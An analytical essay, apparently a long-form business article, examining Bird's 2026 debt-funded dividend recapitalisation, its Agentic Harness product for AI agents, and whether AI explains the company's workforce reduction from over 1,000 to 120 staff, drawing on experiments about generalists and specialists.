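On 23 September 2026 Bird announced $450 million of debt financing. Its press release, *Bird.com secures $450m financing as it launches communications infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), names J.P. Morgan, Capital One and Citi as the leading banks. Of the total, $400 million is a term loan, which a company receives as a lump sum and repays by an agreed date. The other $50 million is a revolving credit facility, which Bird can draw on, repay and draw on again, so it may never owe the full $450 million.

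Bird called the deal a dividend recapitalisation, in which a company borrows money to pay its shareholders, instead of paying them out of past profits as in an ordinary dividend. The shareholders get cash without having to sell the company, and the company uses its future income to pay the interest and repay the loan. If business goes badly, the lenders have to be paid before the shareholders get anything more.

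Suppose Bird was worth $1.6 billion before the deal, had no debt, and paid out the whole $400 million in proportion to shareholdings. A venture capital firm with 10% would receive $40 million, and a former engineer with 0.01% would receive $40,000. Both could keep their shares, but Bird's shares together would then be worth about $1.2 billion, because the company would owe $400 million. The deal would turn part of what shareholders own into cash without making them richer on paper.

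(The $1.6 billion is only an illustration. It is about ten times Bird's EBITDA, in the middle of the range that Bird quoted for similar companies during the CM.com bid. Bird has not said how much of the loan it is paying out, and some investors may have shares with special rights.)

Tech.eu reported that the money goes to existing shareholders, including current and former employees. Some of the people who lost their jobs in the cuts may therefore benefit. Accel and Atomico had waited since 2017, when they bought their shares, and the stock market listing that Vis once planned for 2021 had still not taken place. *Bird raises $450M and opens infrastructure to AI agents* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that Bird said it was neither going public nor being acquired. Vis told the newspaper De Telegraaf that the financing was his way of pushing back against large American corporations swallowing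 up European technology companies.

van der Ceelen also reported that Bird planned to use the new funding to expand, including in the United States. Bird can't spend the same dollar on a dividend and on an office in New York. It could use the credit line, any part of the loan that it doesn't pay out, or its own free cash flow. But movetheneedle.news noted that Bird had not said it would spend the $450 million on its new AI platform, so it would be wrong to read the deal as a $450 million investment in AI.

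#### How much debt is that?

Lenders usually judge a loan like this by comparing it with EBITDA. The $400 million loan is 2.4 times the 2025 EBITDA of $165 million that Bird reported, or 2.5 times the $157 million in the shareholder letter. If Bird also used its whole credit line, the ratio would be between 2.7 and 2.9. This is a moderate amount of debt, since companies bought by private equity firms often carry five or six times EBITDA.

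The loan is still a big change for a company that reported no debt at the end of 2024. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, it would cost $32 million a year, about a fifth of Bird's 2025 free cash flow. EBITDA excludes interest, so it would not reflect this cost.

The higher profit made a $400 million loan much easier to get. The loan was 4.4 times Bird's 2024 EBITDA of $90 million. At the ratio of 2.4 that the lenders accepted, Bird could have borrowed only about $220 million on its 2024 profit. Most of the increase in profit came from lower costs, so the cost cuts helped to pay for the shareholders' dividend.

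This gives the owners a reason, unrelated to what AI can do, to keep the workforce small. If a company can borrow 2.4 times its EBITDA, eliminating a job that costs €100,000 a year lets it borrow roughly $280,000 more, as long as revenue doesn't fall. There is no evidence that Vis cut jobs for this purpose. The May round was also too small to make much difference, since 30 to 48 salaries come to about 2% to 4% of EBITDA. The larger savings in 2025 mattered far more.

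### A product for other companies' agents

Bird announced a new version of its platform, called Agentic Harness, on the same day. It lets a customer's AI agent send emails, texts and WhatsApp messages, make phone calls, and get its own mobile phone plan.

The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an AI model find and use the tools a service offers. It can also run commands in a terminal. It works with AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the customer doesn't need to build a separate connection for every task. Someone still has to open a Bird account, set up a sender address and decide what the agent may do. Bird has separate permissions for sending messages and for managing mailboxes.

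Bird had introduced the mailboxes in July 2026. They let an agent read the replies to its emails and continue the conversation, which it needs to do to handle a problem that takes several days. Customers can set a mailbox to accept any email, only replies, or only messages from approved senders. They are also responsible for getting people's consent to be contacted, which matters because an agent with a phone line can quickly annoy many people.

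Agentic Harness is a product for Bird's customers, so it doesn't show what AI does inside Bird. It also came too late to explain the cuts, although Bird may have used parts of it internally before the launch.

It could, however, reduce the work for Bird's staff in future. Bird's *Communications infrastructure your AI agents operate* invites developers to copy a prompt into a coding agent, which then installs Bird's tools. A developer who got stuck on this step used to write to Bird's support team or ask a customer success manager. Now the customer's own AI can read the instructions and fix the mistake. If this works well, Bird needs fewer people to help new customers get started, and it doesn't pay for the AI that does the work.

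#### "We didn't automate to cut headcount"

Bird used the announcement to present itself as an example of what automation can do. It said its workforce had fallen from more than 1,000 people at its peak to 120, and reported this alongside its 2025 EBITDA of $165 million. Dividing that EBITDA by 120 gives almost $1.4 million per employee, which is misleading because Bird had more employees in 2025 than the 120 it had in September 2026.

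"We didn't automate to cut headcount," Vis said in the announcement, adding that the aim was higher productivity. This describes his intentions, and it can be true even if automation did eliminate jobs. In his note in May, he had listed automation among the reasons for cutting a fifth of the workforce.

If software lets each employee do twice as much, a company can keep everyone and produce twice as much, or keep half of them and produce the same amount. Bird cut its workforce by a third in February 2025, from roughly 360 employees to 240, and its net revenue grew by only 9% that year, to $244 million. Net revenue per employee rose from about $620,000 in 2024 to about $1 million in 2025. If Bird had kept all 360 employees and reached the same level, its net revenue would have been about $366 million, 50% more than it reported. But there may not have been enough customers for that much extra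 business, especially with prices falling.

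## October 2026: the claim that AI favours versatile employees

Before October 2026, Vis had mostly explained the cuts by the function or location of the jobs. In 2024 he said Bird no longer needed 90 salespeople, and in 2025 and 2026 he said it wanted fewer jobs in Europe. In October he cited employees' skills, saying that AI had reduced the need for specialists and that companies increasingly valued people with diverse skills. Hindustan Times reported on 19 October that even high-performing employees had lost their jobs because they lacked multidisciplinary skills.

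Vis attributed only part of the change to automation and AI, according to Globes' *המנכ”ל שפיטר 90% מהעובדים שלו. ומה הוא בכל זאת מגייס?* (2026), an article that the Israeli business newspaper had published six days earlier. (Its Hebrew headline has him firing 90% of his employees, which overstates it, since many of them left outside the announced rounds.)

A specialist here is someone a company hires for depth in one function, such as sales operations or data analysis. A versatile employee can do work that a company used to divide among several functions. The remark about high performers is the most unusual part of what Vis said, because companies that cut staff usually suggest that they kept their best people. Vis was saying that someone could be excellent at a job and still lose it because Bird no longer wanted a separate person to do it.

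### How one person could replace several specialists

Suppose a furniture chain already sends delivery texts through Bird and now wants to send WhatsApp messages to customers in Brazil. Someone has to price the messages, amend the contract, connect the new channel, write the message templates and set up a report on how many messages arrive. At a large company, these five steps might go to a salesperson, a lawyer, an engineer, a marketer and a data analyst.

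Each of them is quick at their own step. But every time the work changes hands, the next person has to read up on the customer, ask about whatever is missing and fit the request in among others. If the engineer finds that the contract doesn't cover Brazilian phone numbers, the request goes back to the lawyer. One person doing all five steps would avoid these handoffs, but would be slow at most of them and might be unable to do some steps.

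The salesperson may not know how to query a database, but can ask a language model in plain English what share of last week's messages to Brazil failed. The model writes and runs the query, and the salesperson compares the total with the customer's invoice. A data analyst would probably have done it better and noticed more, but the customer only wanted to know whether the messages were arriving.

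Some made-up numbers show how this could reduce the work. Five specialists each need 2 hours for one step, and each of the four handoffs between them takes 3 hours, so the task takes 10 hours of work and 12 hours of handoffs, or 22 hours in total. One person doing all five steps without AI needs 5 hours per step, or 25 hours, so the company is better off with specialists. If AI reduces that to 3 hours per step, the total falls to 15 hours, about a third less than the specialists need.

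The versatile employee breaks even at 4.4 hours per step (22 divided by 5), so AI doesn't have to make this person as good as the specialists. At 3 hours per step, the versatile employee is 50% slower than a specialist at every step but finishes the whole job sooner. The data analyst loses their job despite remaining the fastest person at data analysis, which is what Vis said happened to some of Bird's high performers.

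### Mistakes, waiting time and specialists with AI

The 3 hours per step have to include checking the AI's output. If checking and correcting it takes another hour and a half per step, the total is 22.5 hours and the specialists are faster again. Checking is also harder for someone outside the field. A lawyer may see at a glance that a clause gives the customer an unlimited right to refunds, while a salesperson may miss this even after reading the clause several times.

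Some mistakes will get through. The versatile employee's advantage is 7 hours per job, so if a missed mistake takes 35 hours to fix, one in every five jobs cancels the advantage. If it takes 350 hours, because Bird has to deal with thousands of people who received messages they never agreed to, one in every 50 jobs cancels it. Vis's claim is therefore much more plausible for an internal report, where someone can correct a wrong number the next day, than for contracts or for software that sends messages to millions of phones.

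Headcount depends on paid hours, so it also matters what happens during a handoff. If the request just sits in a queue while the specialists work on other things, the customer waits 22 hours but the company pays for only 10 hours of work. The versatile employee delivers in 15 hours, all of them paid, so the customer gets the result sooner but the company needs 50% more labour. If half of each handoff is real work, such as reading and answering questions, the specialists' paid time rises to 16 hours and the versatile employee saves the company only one hour.

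In the comparison above, only the versatile employee uses AI, which isn't realistic at a company that has bought or built AI tools for everyone. The next table adds specialists who use AI, and a team of two in which each person covers two or three neighbouring steps. The numbers are again invented, and this time I count the handoffs as work.

| People sharing the job | No AI | AI speeds up the steps | AI also cuts each handoff to 1 hour |
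|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 hours (5 per step) | 15 hours (3 per step) | 15 hours |
| Two | 20.5 hours (3.5 per step) | 13 hours (2 per step) | 11 hours |
| Five | 22 hours (2 per step) | 17 hours (1 per step) | 9 hours |

Two people who each cover a few related steps do better than both extremes even without AI, so moderately versatile employees may have been valuable before AI too. When AI speeds up only the steps, five specialists drop from second place to last, as Vis's claim implies. But when AI also shortens the handoffs, five specialists become the best choice by a clear margin.

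Short handoffs are quite realistic. Summarising documents is one of the things language models do best, and a model can produce a summary of the contract, the emails and the support tickets for the next person in a minute. Bird's move to a single platform should also have made handoffs between its remaining specialists much easier.

### Becker and Murphy on the cost of coordination

Economists have a standard account of this trade-off. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise, since a village can't keep a full-time maker of door hinges busy. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits specialisation more than market size does.

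In a simple version of their model, a team of *n* people divides up a set of tasks, and output per person is

*y = B(H, n) − C(n)*

*B* is the benefit of specialising. It rises with *n*, because in a larger team each person does a narrower range of tasks and gets better at them. *H* is general knowledge, which also raises output. *C* is the cost of coordination, which also rises with *n*, because more people have to communicate and each depends on more colleagues who might misunderstand something or do less than their share. The best team size is where adding another person would raise *B* by as much as it raises *C*.

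If AI lets people do unfamiliar tasks adequately, narrowing someone's job brings less benefit, and the best team becomes smaller and more versatile. But AI could also make communication between specialists easier, which would make the best team larger and more specialised. Vis's claim holds only if the first effect is bigger.

Becker and Murphy also expected people to specialise more as knowledge grows, because knowing one part of it well becomes more valuable. Doctors, for example, have divided medicine into more and more fields, although patients with several illnesses then need several doctors who have to talk to each other. AI could continue this trend if it mostly helps experts go deeper into their own subjects. The theory is compatible with AI favouring either specialists or versatile employees, so experiments are needed to find out how well people do outside their own field.

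### Experiments on people working outside their field

#### Procter & Gamble: one person with AI matched a pair without it

The best experimental support for Vis's claim comes from a study at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals from the company's commercial and research and development sides spend a day developing ideas for new products in their own business areas. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair made up of one person from each side, and with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Experts then graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

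| Group | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 standard deviations |

The gain of 0.37 standard deviations for one person with AI would lift a median proposal to about the 64th percentile, and the gain of 0.24 for two people from different functions without AI would lift it to about the 59th. So one person with AI did at least as well as the pair without it. People working alone with AI also spent about 16% less time than people working alone without it. If a pair without AI took about as long as one person without AI, one person with AI needed about 40% as much labour as the pair.

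The content of the proposals is even more relevant to Bird. Without AI, research and development staff tended to suggest technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and both groups produced balanced proposals. The AI seems to have supplied much of what a colleague from the other group would have contributed.

However, the participants only proposed products and didn't have to make or sell them. If a proposal for a new detergent contains a chemical mistake, a specialist can catch it later, before it ruins anyone's clothes. The 15 hours in the example above are for a finished job, including the steps where mistakes do serious damage. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, so a second specialist was still useful when the company wanted an exceptional idea.

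#### IG: AI helped some outsiders much more than others

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI lets people from outside an occupation do as well as those inside it. They had 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company, produce articles for its website, which is normally a job for its web analysts. The outsiders were marketing specialists, whose usual work is fairly close to that of the web analysts, and technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists, whose work is much further from it.

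The employees had to plan an article and then write it. AI helped all the groups with the plan, and both groups of outsiders, the marketing and technology specialists, did about as well as the web analysts. When it came to writing, marketing specialists with AI again matched the web analysts, but technology specialists with the same AI did not, which is the "wall" in the title.

The researchers attribute the result to how far each group's knowledge was from the task. AI can give everyone a decent draft, but someone then has to decide what to keep, what to change and when the article is good enough. A marketer knows what makes a reader continue past the first paragraph, while a developer may cut it because it looks like padding.

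This suggests that Bird's employees could take on related jobs more safely than unrelated ones. A salesperson could probably take over some marketing and customer support, and an engineer could take over some data analysis. It would be riskier to have the engineer handle contracts or the lawyer write software. A company that relied on this result would keep fewer kinds of specialist, each covering a group of related jobs. That is closer to the teams of two in the table than to one person doing everything.

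The study had a small sample, 78 people in three groups, and covered only one kind of work, writing web articles. Models have also improved a lot since then. A better model could lower the wall by writing drafts that the developer wouldn't need to edit. It would help less with tasks where the right answer depends on information that isn't in the model's documents, such as what a customer agreed to on the phone.

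#### Capability without learning

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer, Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Boston Consulting Group that found a large gain from using ChatGPT, but also a weakness in that gain. Consultants attempted data science tasks that most of them could not normally do. On a coding task, those with ChatGPT achieved 86% of the score of the firm's own data scientists and scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it. They also finished about 10% faster than the data scientists.

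That is close to what Vis describes, because a consultant who can do most of a data scientist's coding is a more versatile employee. But the consultants' new ability depended on the tool, and a later test gave no sign that they had learned the skill by using it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked at learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete programming tasks with a code library they had never used before. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the difference was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group completed the tasks only slightly faster, by a margin small enough to be chance.

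Engineers who let the AI write the code generally learned little, while some who asked it to explain things did well on the quiz. So a company may be able to train versatile employees with AI if it gives them time to ask questions, but one that has just lost most of its staff is likely to have little time for that.

This makes the problem of checking worse, because employees who take over a colleague's work with AI and don't learn the subject won't get much better at noticing the AI's mistakes. They can ask the specialist who used to do the job, but once the specialist has left, they depend on the AI for the work and often for checking it too. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether people catch up over months of doing the same job.

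### When AI makes expert work more valuable

In *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on specialists' wages depends on which of their tasks it takes over. Most jobs mix tasks that need expertise with tasks that don't. If automation takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people can do it and those who can tend to earn more. If it takes over the difficult tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and wages tend to fall.

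Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping, and their remaining work required more judgement. Their wages rose, while the number of them fell. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their work, such as keeping track of stock, and kept more of the physical handling. They became more numerous but were paid less. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over about four decades, using descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate how much expertise it required.

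At a company like Bird, the effect could differ between specialists. Much of a data analyst's value may lie in knowing how to write database queries. If AI writes them, a salesperson can do that part, and the analyst's expertise is worth less. But an engineer who works on connections to telecom operators may spend half the day on routine code and the other half on faults nobody has seen before. If AI takes over the routine code, the engineer can spend the whole day on the faults, and it would be a mistake for Bird to replace this person with a generalist. The theory predicts that there will be fewer such engineers and that they will be paid more.

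AI may reduce the number of specialists a company needs while making the ones it keeps more important, so the claim that "AI reduces the need for specialists" is too broad.

#### xAI let generalists go and looked for specialists

Elon Musk's AI company xAI did roughly the opposite of what Vis recommends. In September 2025 it laid off about 500 people, or about a third of the team that helped to train its chatbot, Grok, Business Insider reported. Most were generalist "AI tutors", who wrote, labelled and graded material on all sorts of subjects. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors in fields such as science, finance and medicine tenfold.

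This makes sense for xAI's work. Almost anyone can correct a chatbot that gets simple questions wrong. Once it answers those well, an ordinary tutor has little left to correct, but a doctor can still spot a wrong diagnosis that sounds convincing. In Autor and Thompson's terms, better AI had removed the easier part of the tutors' work and left the part that needs expertise.

The xAI case is an imperfect counterexample to Vis's claim. An AI tutor's job is to supply knowledge that the model lacks, whereas Bird's staff have to serve customers and keep a messaging system running. The word "generalist" also means something different in the two cases. xAI's generalist tutors did work that didn't require deep knowledge of any one field, while Vis wants people with useful skills in several. Someone who could both debug software and negotiate a contract might have qualified as a specialist tutor at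 xAI and as a versatile employee at Bird.

#### Other employers disagree about whom to hire

Ford rehired 350 veteran engineers, which Human Resources Director's *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (2026) treats as a sign of how far companies can go in replacing human expertise with AI. Missed mistakes are very expensive in some work, such as carmaking. A brake fault can mean recalling hundreds of thousands of vehicles, so a few people who have seen the same fault before can easily be worth their salaries.

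In *Structuring a modern AI team*, Linkov (2025), head of machine learning at the company Wisedocs, advises companies to start with the work they can't yet do, then build a team for it that balances generalists, specialists and people who know the industry. They also need humans who are accountable for the results. Linkov offers this as a practitioner and doesn't test it, but the advice fits the experiments better than a general preference for generalists or specialists. A company whose customers wait days for a simple answer may need generalists, while one whose messages keep failing in Brazil needs someone who understands Brazilian operators.

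After replacing most of its staff, the software company IgniteTech recruited what it called "AI innovation specialists" for sales, finance, marketing and other departments, and its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, said that he really needed to recruit for belief, according to Fortune (2025). Vaughan's specialists and Vis's versatile employees may be much the same kind of people. Both men wanted staff who were willing to change how they worked, and someone keen to use AI will probably try tasks outside their own job sooner than someone who distrusts it.

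### Did Bird keep the most productive people, or just the most versatile?

If Bird let people go because they lacked multidisciplinary skills, the 120 who remain will be versatile whether or not versatile people are more productive. To show that AI made such people more valuable, Vis would need evidence that they get more done than the specialists would have done with the same tools.

A company that shrinks needs more versatile people even without AI. Suppose payroll took two full-time employees when Bird had 800 staff. If the payroll work per staff member stays the same, a staff of 120 takes less than a third of one employee's time, so whoever does payroll must also do other work. Adam Smith argued that people can specialise less in a smaller market, and the same applies inside a company. Start-ups have always worked this way, and Vis wanted Bird to work like one again. So although AI may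 have let Bird shrink by making its employees versatile, Bird may have needed versatile employees at least as much because it had shrunk.

The criterion also fits some of the departures poorly. In his November 2022 email, Vis did not say that the people leaving lacked skills in other fields. The 90 people Bird dismissed in 2024 all worked in sales, which looks more like a decision about a department than 90 separate judgements about who could also write code or handle support. The dismissals would still be consistent with Vis's claim if he had first looked for versatile people in sales and moved them elsewhere.

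The main reason Brussels Signal reported for the May 2026 cuts was location, which an employee in Amsterdam could not change by being versatile. Bird's plans to hire engineers and salespeople in the United States also suggest that it was still recruiting by function to some extent. It may have looked for engineers who could also talk to customers, but they would still be specialists with a broader range of skills.

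Most of the people who left after February 2025 were not part of an announced round, and Bird didn't choose who resigned. Versatile employees may have been more likely to leave, because they can apply for more kinds of jobs, so Bird could have lost some of the people Vis would most have liked to keep.

His claim is probably partly true. In the Procter & Gamble and Boston Consulting Group experiments, people doing unfamiliar work made large gains with AI, and models have become much better since. If Bird gave its salespeople an AI that could answer questions about contracts and data, they plausibly stopped needing some of their colleagues. This is most likely for work close to their own, where they could recognise a bad answer.

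But the researchers at Procter & Gamble chose at random who got AI, so those people were, on average, no more talented or motivated than the rest. At Bird, managers chose whom to let go, other employees chose to leave, and prices, products and offices changed at the same time. Bird could still use its records to compare how quickly specialists and versatile employees completed similar work in the months when both had AI, and how often someone else had to correct it. It could also check whether the high performers it let go had been slower at the whole job, or only less willing to take on other people's work.

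## How much of the reduction AI can account for

AI could have reduced Bird's workforce in two ways. Managers may have cut a job because software took over the work, or someone may have resigned for another reason and AI made it unnecessary to replace them. Counting both, AI's share of the reduction is how many more people Bird would employ today if language models had never become useful at work and everything else had happened as it did. Nobody can measure that number directly, but the dates on which people left limit how large it can be.

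### Adding up the announced rounds

If Bird had exactly 1,000 employees in October 2022, the late-2022 reduction, which Vis put at around 31%, would be 310 people. TechCrunch reported that Bird then dismissed 90 people in February 2024 and another 120, roughly a third of the workforce, in February 2025. Brussels Signal put the May 2026 cut at around 20%, which would be 30 people if it took Bird from 150 employees to 120. On these figures, the four cuts account for 550 of the 880 jobs lost, leaving 330 departures that Bird never announced.

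However, press reports from 2022 put that year's cuts at 240 or 250 people, so Bird must have had about 790 employees in October. The table shows how this changes the result if the peak was 1,000 employees or if it was 850, the highest figure Bird published at the time.

| | 1,000 at the peak and in October 2022 | 1,000 at the peak, 790 in October 2022 | 850 at the peak, 790 in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
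| Late 2022 | 310 | 245 | 245 |
| February 2024 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| February 2025 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| May 2026 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All announced rounds | 550 | 485 | 485 |
| Other net departures | 330 | 395 | 245 |
| Total fall, to 120 | 880 | 880 | 730 |
| Share outside the announced rounds | 38% | 45% | 34% |

(The May 2026 round could have removed up to 48 jobs, which would lower the last row by about two percentage points.)

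The middle column fits both Bird's own peak figure and the press figures, but only if 210 people, a fifth of the workforce, left before the first layoffs. That would be surprising, since Vis wrote in his email that November that the company was growing faster than its peers. The true peak may therefore have been lower.

Bird's annual accounts could show whether headcount peaked at 1,000 or 850, because Dutch law requires larger companies to state their average number of employees for the year. If headcount peaked in January 2022 and fell steadily until October, the average for 2022 would be about 860 with a peak of 1,000, and about 795 with a peak of 850.

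An undated Y Combinator profile gives another figure, a team of 500. It uses the name Bird, which the company adopted in February 2024, but by then the company had only about 450 employees. Someone probably updated the name but left a staff number from 2023.

### Three years or more than four?

If headcount fell steadily during 2023, Bird had about 480 employees in October of that year, three years before Vis's claim. It then lost about 360 people, or 75%, over those three years. That is still a very large cut, but about 520 of the total reduction of 880 had already happened by October 2023.

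The phrase "three years" may come from an earlier statement. Silicon Canals quotes Vis looking back on "the past 3 years", which began around the start of 2022, when Bird published its letter for 2024. Headcount was down 70% by then. The September 2026 announcement compared the peak with the current 120 employees, and in October Globes gave the period as about three years and Hindustan Times as three. If the peak came in early 2022, the whole reduction took more than four and a half years.

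The next table uses the middle column from above and shows that more than half of Bird's reduction from 1,000 employees to 120 happened before October 2023. The timing matters because of what AI could do when the cuts were made, and businesses could buy generative AI throughout the period after that date.

| Period | Fall in headcount | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak to October 2022 | 210 | ChatGPT not yet released |
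| Late 2022 | 245 | Decisions made before ChatGPT's release |
| 2023 and January 2024 | 95 | Businesses mostly experimenting |
| February 2024 | 90 | Could answer routine enquiries |
| February 2025 | 120 | Bird was selling an "AI employee" for customer service |
| March 2025 to September 2026 | 120 | Bird had agents that could take actions in its systems |

The last three rows add up to 330 people. (The number of unannounced departures in the simplest calculation is also 330, by coincidence.) Even if AI were responsible for every departure since February 2024, it would account for 38% of the fall from 1,000 employees, or 49% of the fall from the 790 employees of October 2022.

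Even without AI, Bird would have had little reason to rehire any of the first 455 people. The revenue it kept after paying service providers and cloud companies grew by only about 6% in two years, from about €163 million in 2022 to about €172 million in 2024, and a business growing that slowly doesn't need to hire hundreds of people.

### Other reasons Bird got smaller

#### Over-hiring and acquisitions

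Over-hiring is fairly easy to tell apart from AI as a cause, because cuts that correct it should come early and stop once the company is back to a sensible size. Vis's admission and the dates of the cuts, both public, point to over-hiring in 2022. Over-hiring could also explain some later cuts, because until the February 2025 round, which left about 240 employees, Bird was only returning to its July 2019 size of nearly 250, though with a larger business. It can't easily explain the last halving, to 120, which left Bird smaller than it was in 2018, when it had nearly 200 employees.

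Acquisitions left Bird with duplicate departments. Separating their effect from that of AI would require a list of the lost jobs by function and by the company each person originally joined. If Bird closed one of two payroll teams, the cause was a merger, whereas software better explains halving a single team. Bird's announcements don't break down the cuts this way. Vis admitted that integration had been slow, so some duplicate jobs may have survived into 2023 or 2024 and been cut in a round that Bird later linked to AI.

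#### Merging software

Silicon Canals reported that Bird cut its operating expenses by 17% in 2024 and partly credited its move from more than 35 systems to one. However, average headcount also fell by about 26% that year, from roughly 500 to 370. If salaries made up 60% of operating expenses, the smaller payroll alone would have cut those expenses by about 16%. Cancelled software contracts would then have saved very little, unless other costs rose.

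Merging software could still have made some of the jobs unnecessary. The dates on which Bird switched off each old system and switched on each AI agent would help show which jobs these were. If a sales administrator's job disappeared after Bird dropped Salesforce but before it had an agent for sales, it disappeared because of the shared database. Bird has named several of the systems it dropped, but its published accounts don't include these dates.

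#### Relocation

Moving jobs to another country can reduce the total, because some people refuse to move and the company doesn't replace all of them. Bird also seems to have closed offices. Y Combinator's profile lists Singapore, Dublin, Shanghai, Sydney, London, Bogotá and Asunción among nine hubs, and describes Bird as a "Work Anywhere" company. Of those seven, only Singapore was on the list of offices that Vis announced in February 2025, when he was also ending most work from home. A company that closes its Sydney office no longer needs anyone to run it, and salespeople who know the Australian market are less useful elsewhere.

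Job adverts could help distinguish job cuts caused by relocation from those caused by AI. If Bird dismissed an engineer in Amsterdam and advertised the same job in New York, it moved the job. If it never advertised the job again, AI is one possible reason. Anyone with archived copies of Bird's careers page could count these adverts, but the count would be incomplete because companies also hire through recruiters and personal contacts.

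#### Fewer products

Bird wrote in its review of 2025 that it had chosen to "stop selling pieces of a platform" and offer one complete marketing product. Each product needs its own engineers, documentation and prices, and support staff who know its faults. A company that combines five products into one can therefore cut many jobs without automating anything.

Dropping customers would have a similar effect, but there is little sign that Bird did so. Y Combinator's profile lists nearly 20,000 customers, and Bird more recently claimed about 50,000, although it may have changed how it counts them. In a statement during its bid for CM.com, Bird emphasised its relationships with very large American companies. A few very large customers need fewer account managers than many smaller ones sending the same total number of messages.

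Companies usually announce product closures publicly, because customers need time to switch. They don't normally publish staff numbers for each product, so an outsider could tell which products Bird closed but not how many jobs each closure eliminated.

#### Attrition

Between 34% and 45% of the reduction happened outside the announced layoff rounds, mostly through attrition. We can't infer from attrition why a company chose not to hire, but a gradual fall in headcount can be explained with little role for AI.

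Suppose 15% of Bird's employees left each year, a fairly ordinary rate for a technology company. If it had stopped hiring at the end of 2022, when it had about 545 employees, it would have had about 455 by February 2024. The actual number was about 450, so a hiring freeze alone can explain that fall.

At the same rate, Bird's headcount would have fallen from 240 in March 2025 to about 187 by September 2026. That accounts for 53 of the 72 to 90 people who left outside the May round, and the move out of Amsterdam could easily account for the rest.

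The year after February 2024 is harder to square with Bird's account. Headcount was about 360 both at the beginning and at the end of it. With 15% turnover, Bird must have hired about 54 people that year, just after it had said that AI would let the remaining staff do all the work. (Both figures of 360 come from rounded fractions, so the number of hires could be quite different.)

Only Bird's internal records could show how much of the reduction was due to AI, because that depends on what happened each time someone resigned. A manager may have asked for a replacement and learned that an agent could do the work, or there may have been no work left to do.

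#### Contractors

Bird could also have replaced employees with contractors or an outside firm, which would lower its headcount without reducing the number of people doing its work. There is no evidence that it did, but this would be consistent with its profits. An outsourced support agent in a low-wage country might cost €25,000 a year. A hundred of them would cost €2.5 million, or 3% to 4% of Bird's 2025 operating costs (net revenue minus EBITDA).

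Bird is less likely to have replaced employees with expensive contractors, because its costs fell by about $50 million in 2025. That reduction would have been very difficult if it had simply hired its old engineers back as consultants. Its accounts for 2025 and 2026 could help check this if they list the cost of external staff separately.

### The same tools at other messaging companies

Bird's competitors could buy the same language models. If AI alone let a messaging company manage with an eighth of its staff, they should have shrunk by a similar proportion.

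Twilio is again the best comparison. Its annual reports give both staff numbers and gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs such as operator fees. Gross profit is a fairer measure than revenue here because a company can raise revenue just by passing on higher fees.

| | Bird, 2022 | Bird, 2024 | Twilio, 2022 | Twilio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 790 | about 360 | 8,156 | 5,535 |
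| Gross profit | $171m | $186m | $1.81bn | $2.28bn |
| Gross profit per employee | $217,000 | $517,000 | $222,000 | $412,000 |

Bird and Twilio may not count exactly the same direct costs. Bird's 2022 headcount also predates its layoffs, while Twilio's is from the end of the year, after the first of its two big cuts.

With that caution, Twilio and Bird were almost equally productive in 2022. Over the next two years, gross profit per employee rose by 86% at Twilio and by 138% at Bird. About two-thirds of Twilio's improvement came in 2023, when its headcount fell to 5,867 and AI agents were still rare in business. In 2024, when AI was better, its headcount fell by only another 6%. So a messaging company that had hired too many people could make very large productivity gains by ordinary cost-cutting.

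Bird cut its workforce further than Twilio did, and AI may be part of the reason. Both companies had access to AI, so the difference must come from how they used it or from something else, such as Bird's single platform or narrower range of products.

Infobip, a Croatian-founded competitor, had more than 3,500 employees in 2025, about 15 times as many as Bird after its February layoffs. Its revenue in 2022 was only about 2.7 times MessageBird's, at €1.55 billion against €582 million. Infobip also has the technology to use AI agents, and launched its own platform for them in February 2026, seven months before Bird's Agentic Harness. Sinch, a Swedish competitor, had sales of about 28.7 billion kronor in both 2023 and 2024 and still employed several thousand people. Neither company's figures suggest that AI had made most of a messaging company's staff unnecessary.

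CM.com had the same AI tools, but its profits were falling. In October 2025 it lowered its EBITDA forecast for the year from €22–27 million to €18–20 million. Bird, which was trying to buy CM.com cheaply and had reason to emphasise its problems, cited analysts at Kepler Cheuvreux who found that gross profit in CM.com's wholesale business had halved in a year. Bird made about seven times as much EBITDA as CM.com that year, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the two companies had different customers and products.

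Vis could reasonably reply that these competitors have AI but have not reorganised around it. Large companies are often slow to change, and Bird's founder could push through changes that a listed company's shareholders or managers might resist. In that case, though, the willingness to reorganise matters at least as much as the AI.

### How good is the case for AI?

Bird's 2025 net revenue divided by its 120 employees in September 2026 is about $2 million per person, twice the real figure for 2025. The calculation leaves out people who helped earn that revenue but have since left, such as an engineer who kept the WhatsApp connection running throughout 2025 and left in June 2026.

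Even the lower figure overstates what the remaining employees achieve, because customers keep paying long after the salesperson who signed them has left. Measuring what 120 employees can do would require results for a full year with about that many, and such a year can't end before the autumn of 2027.

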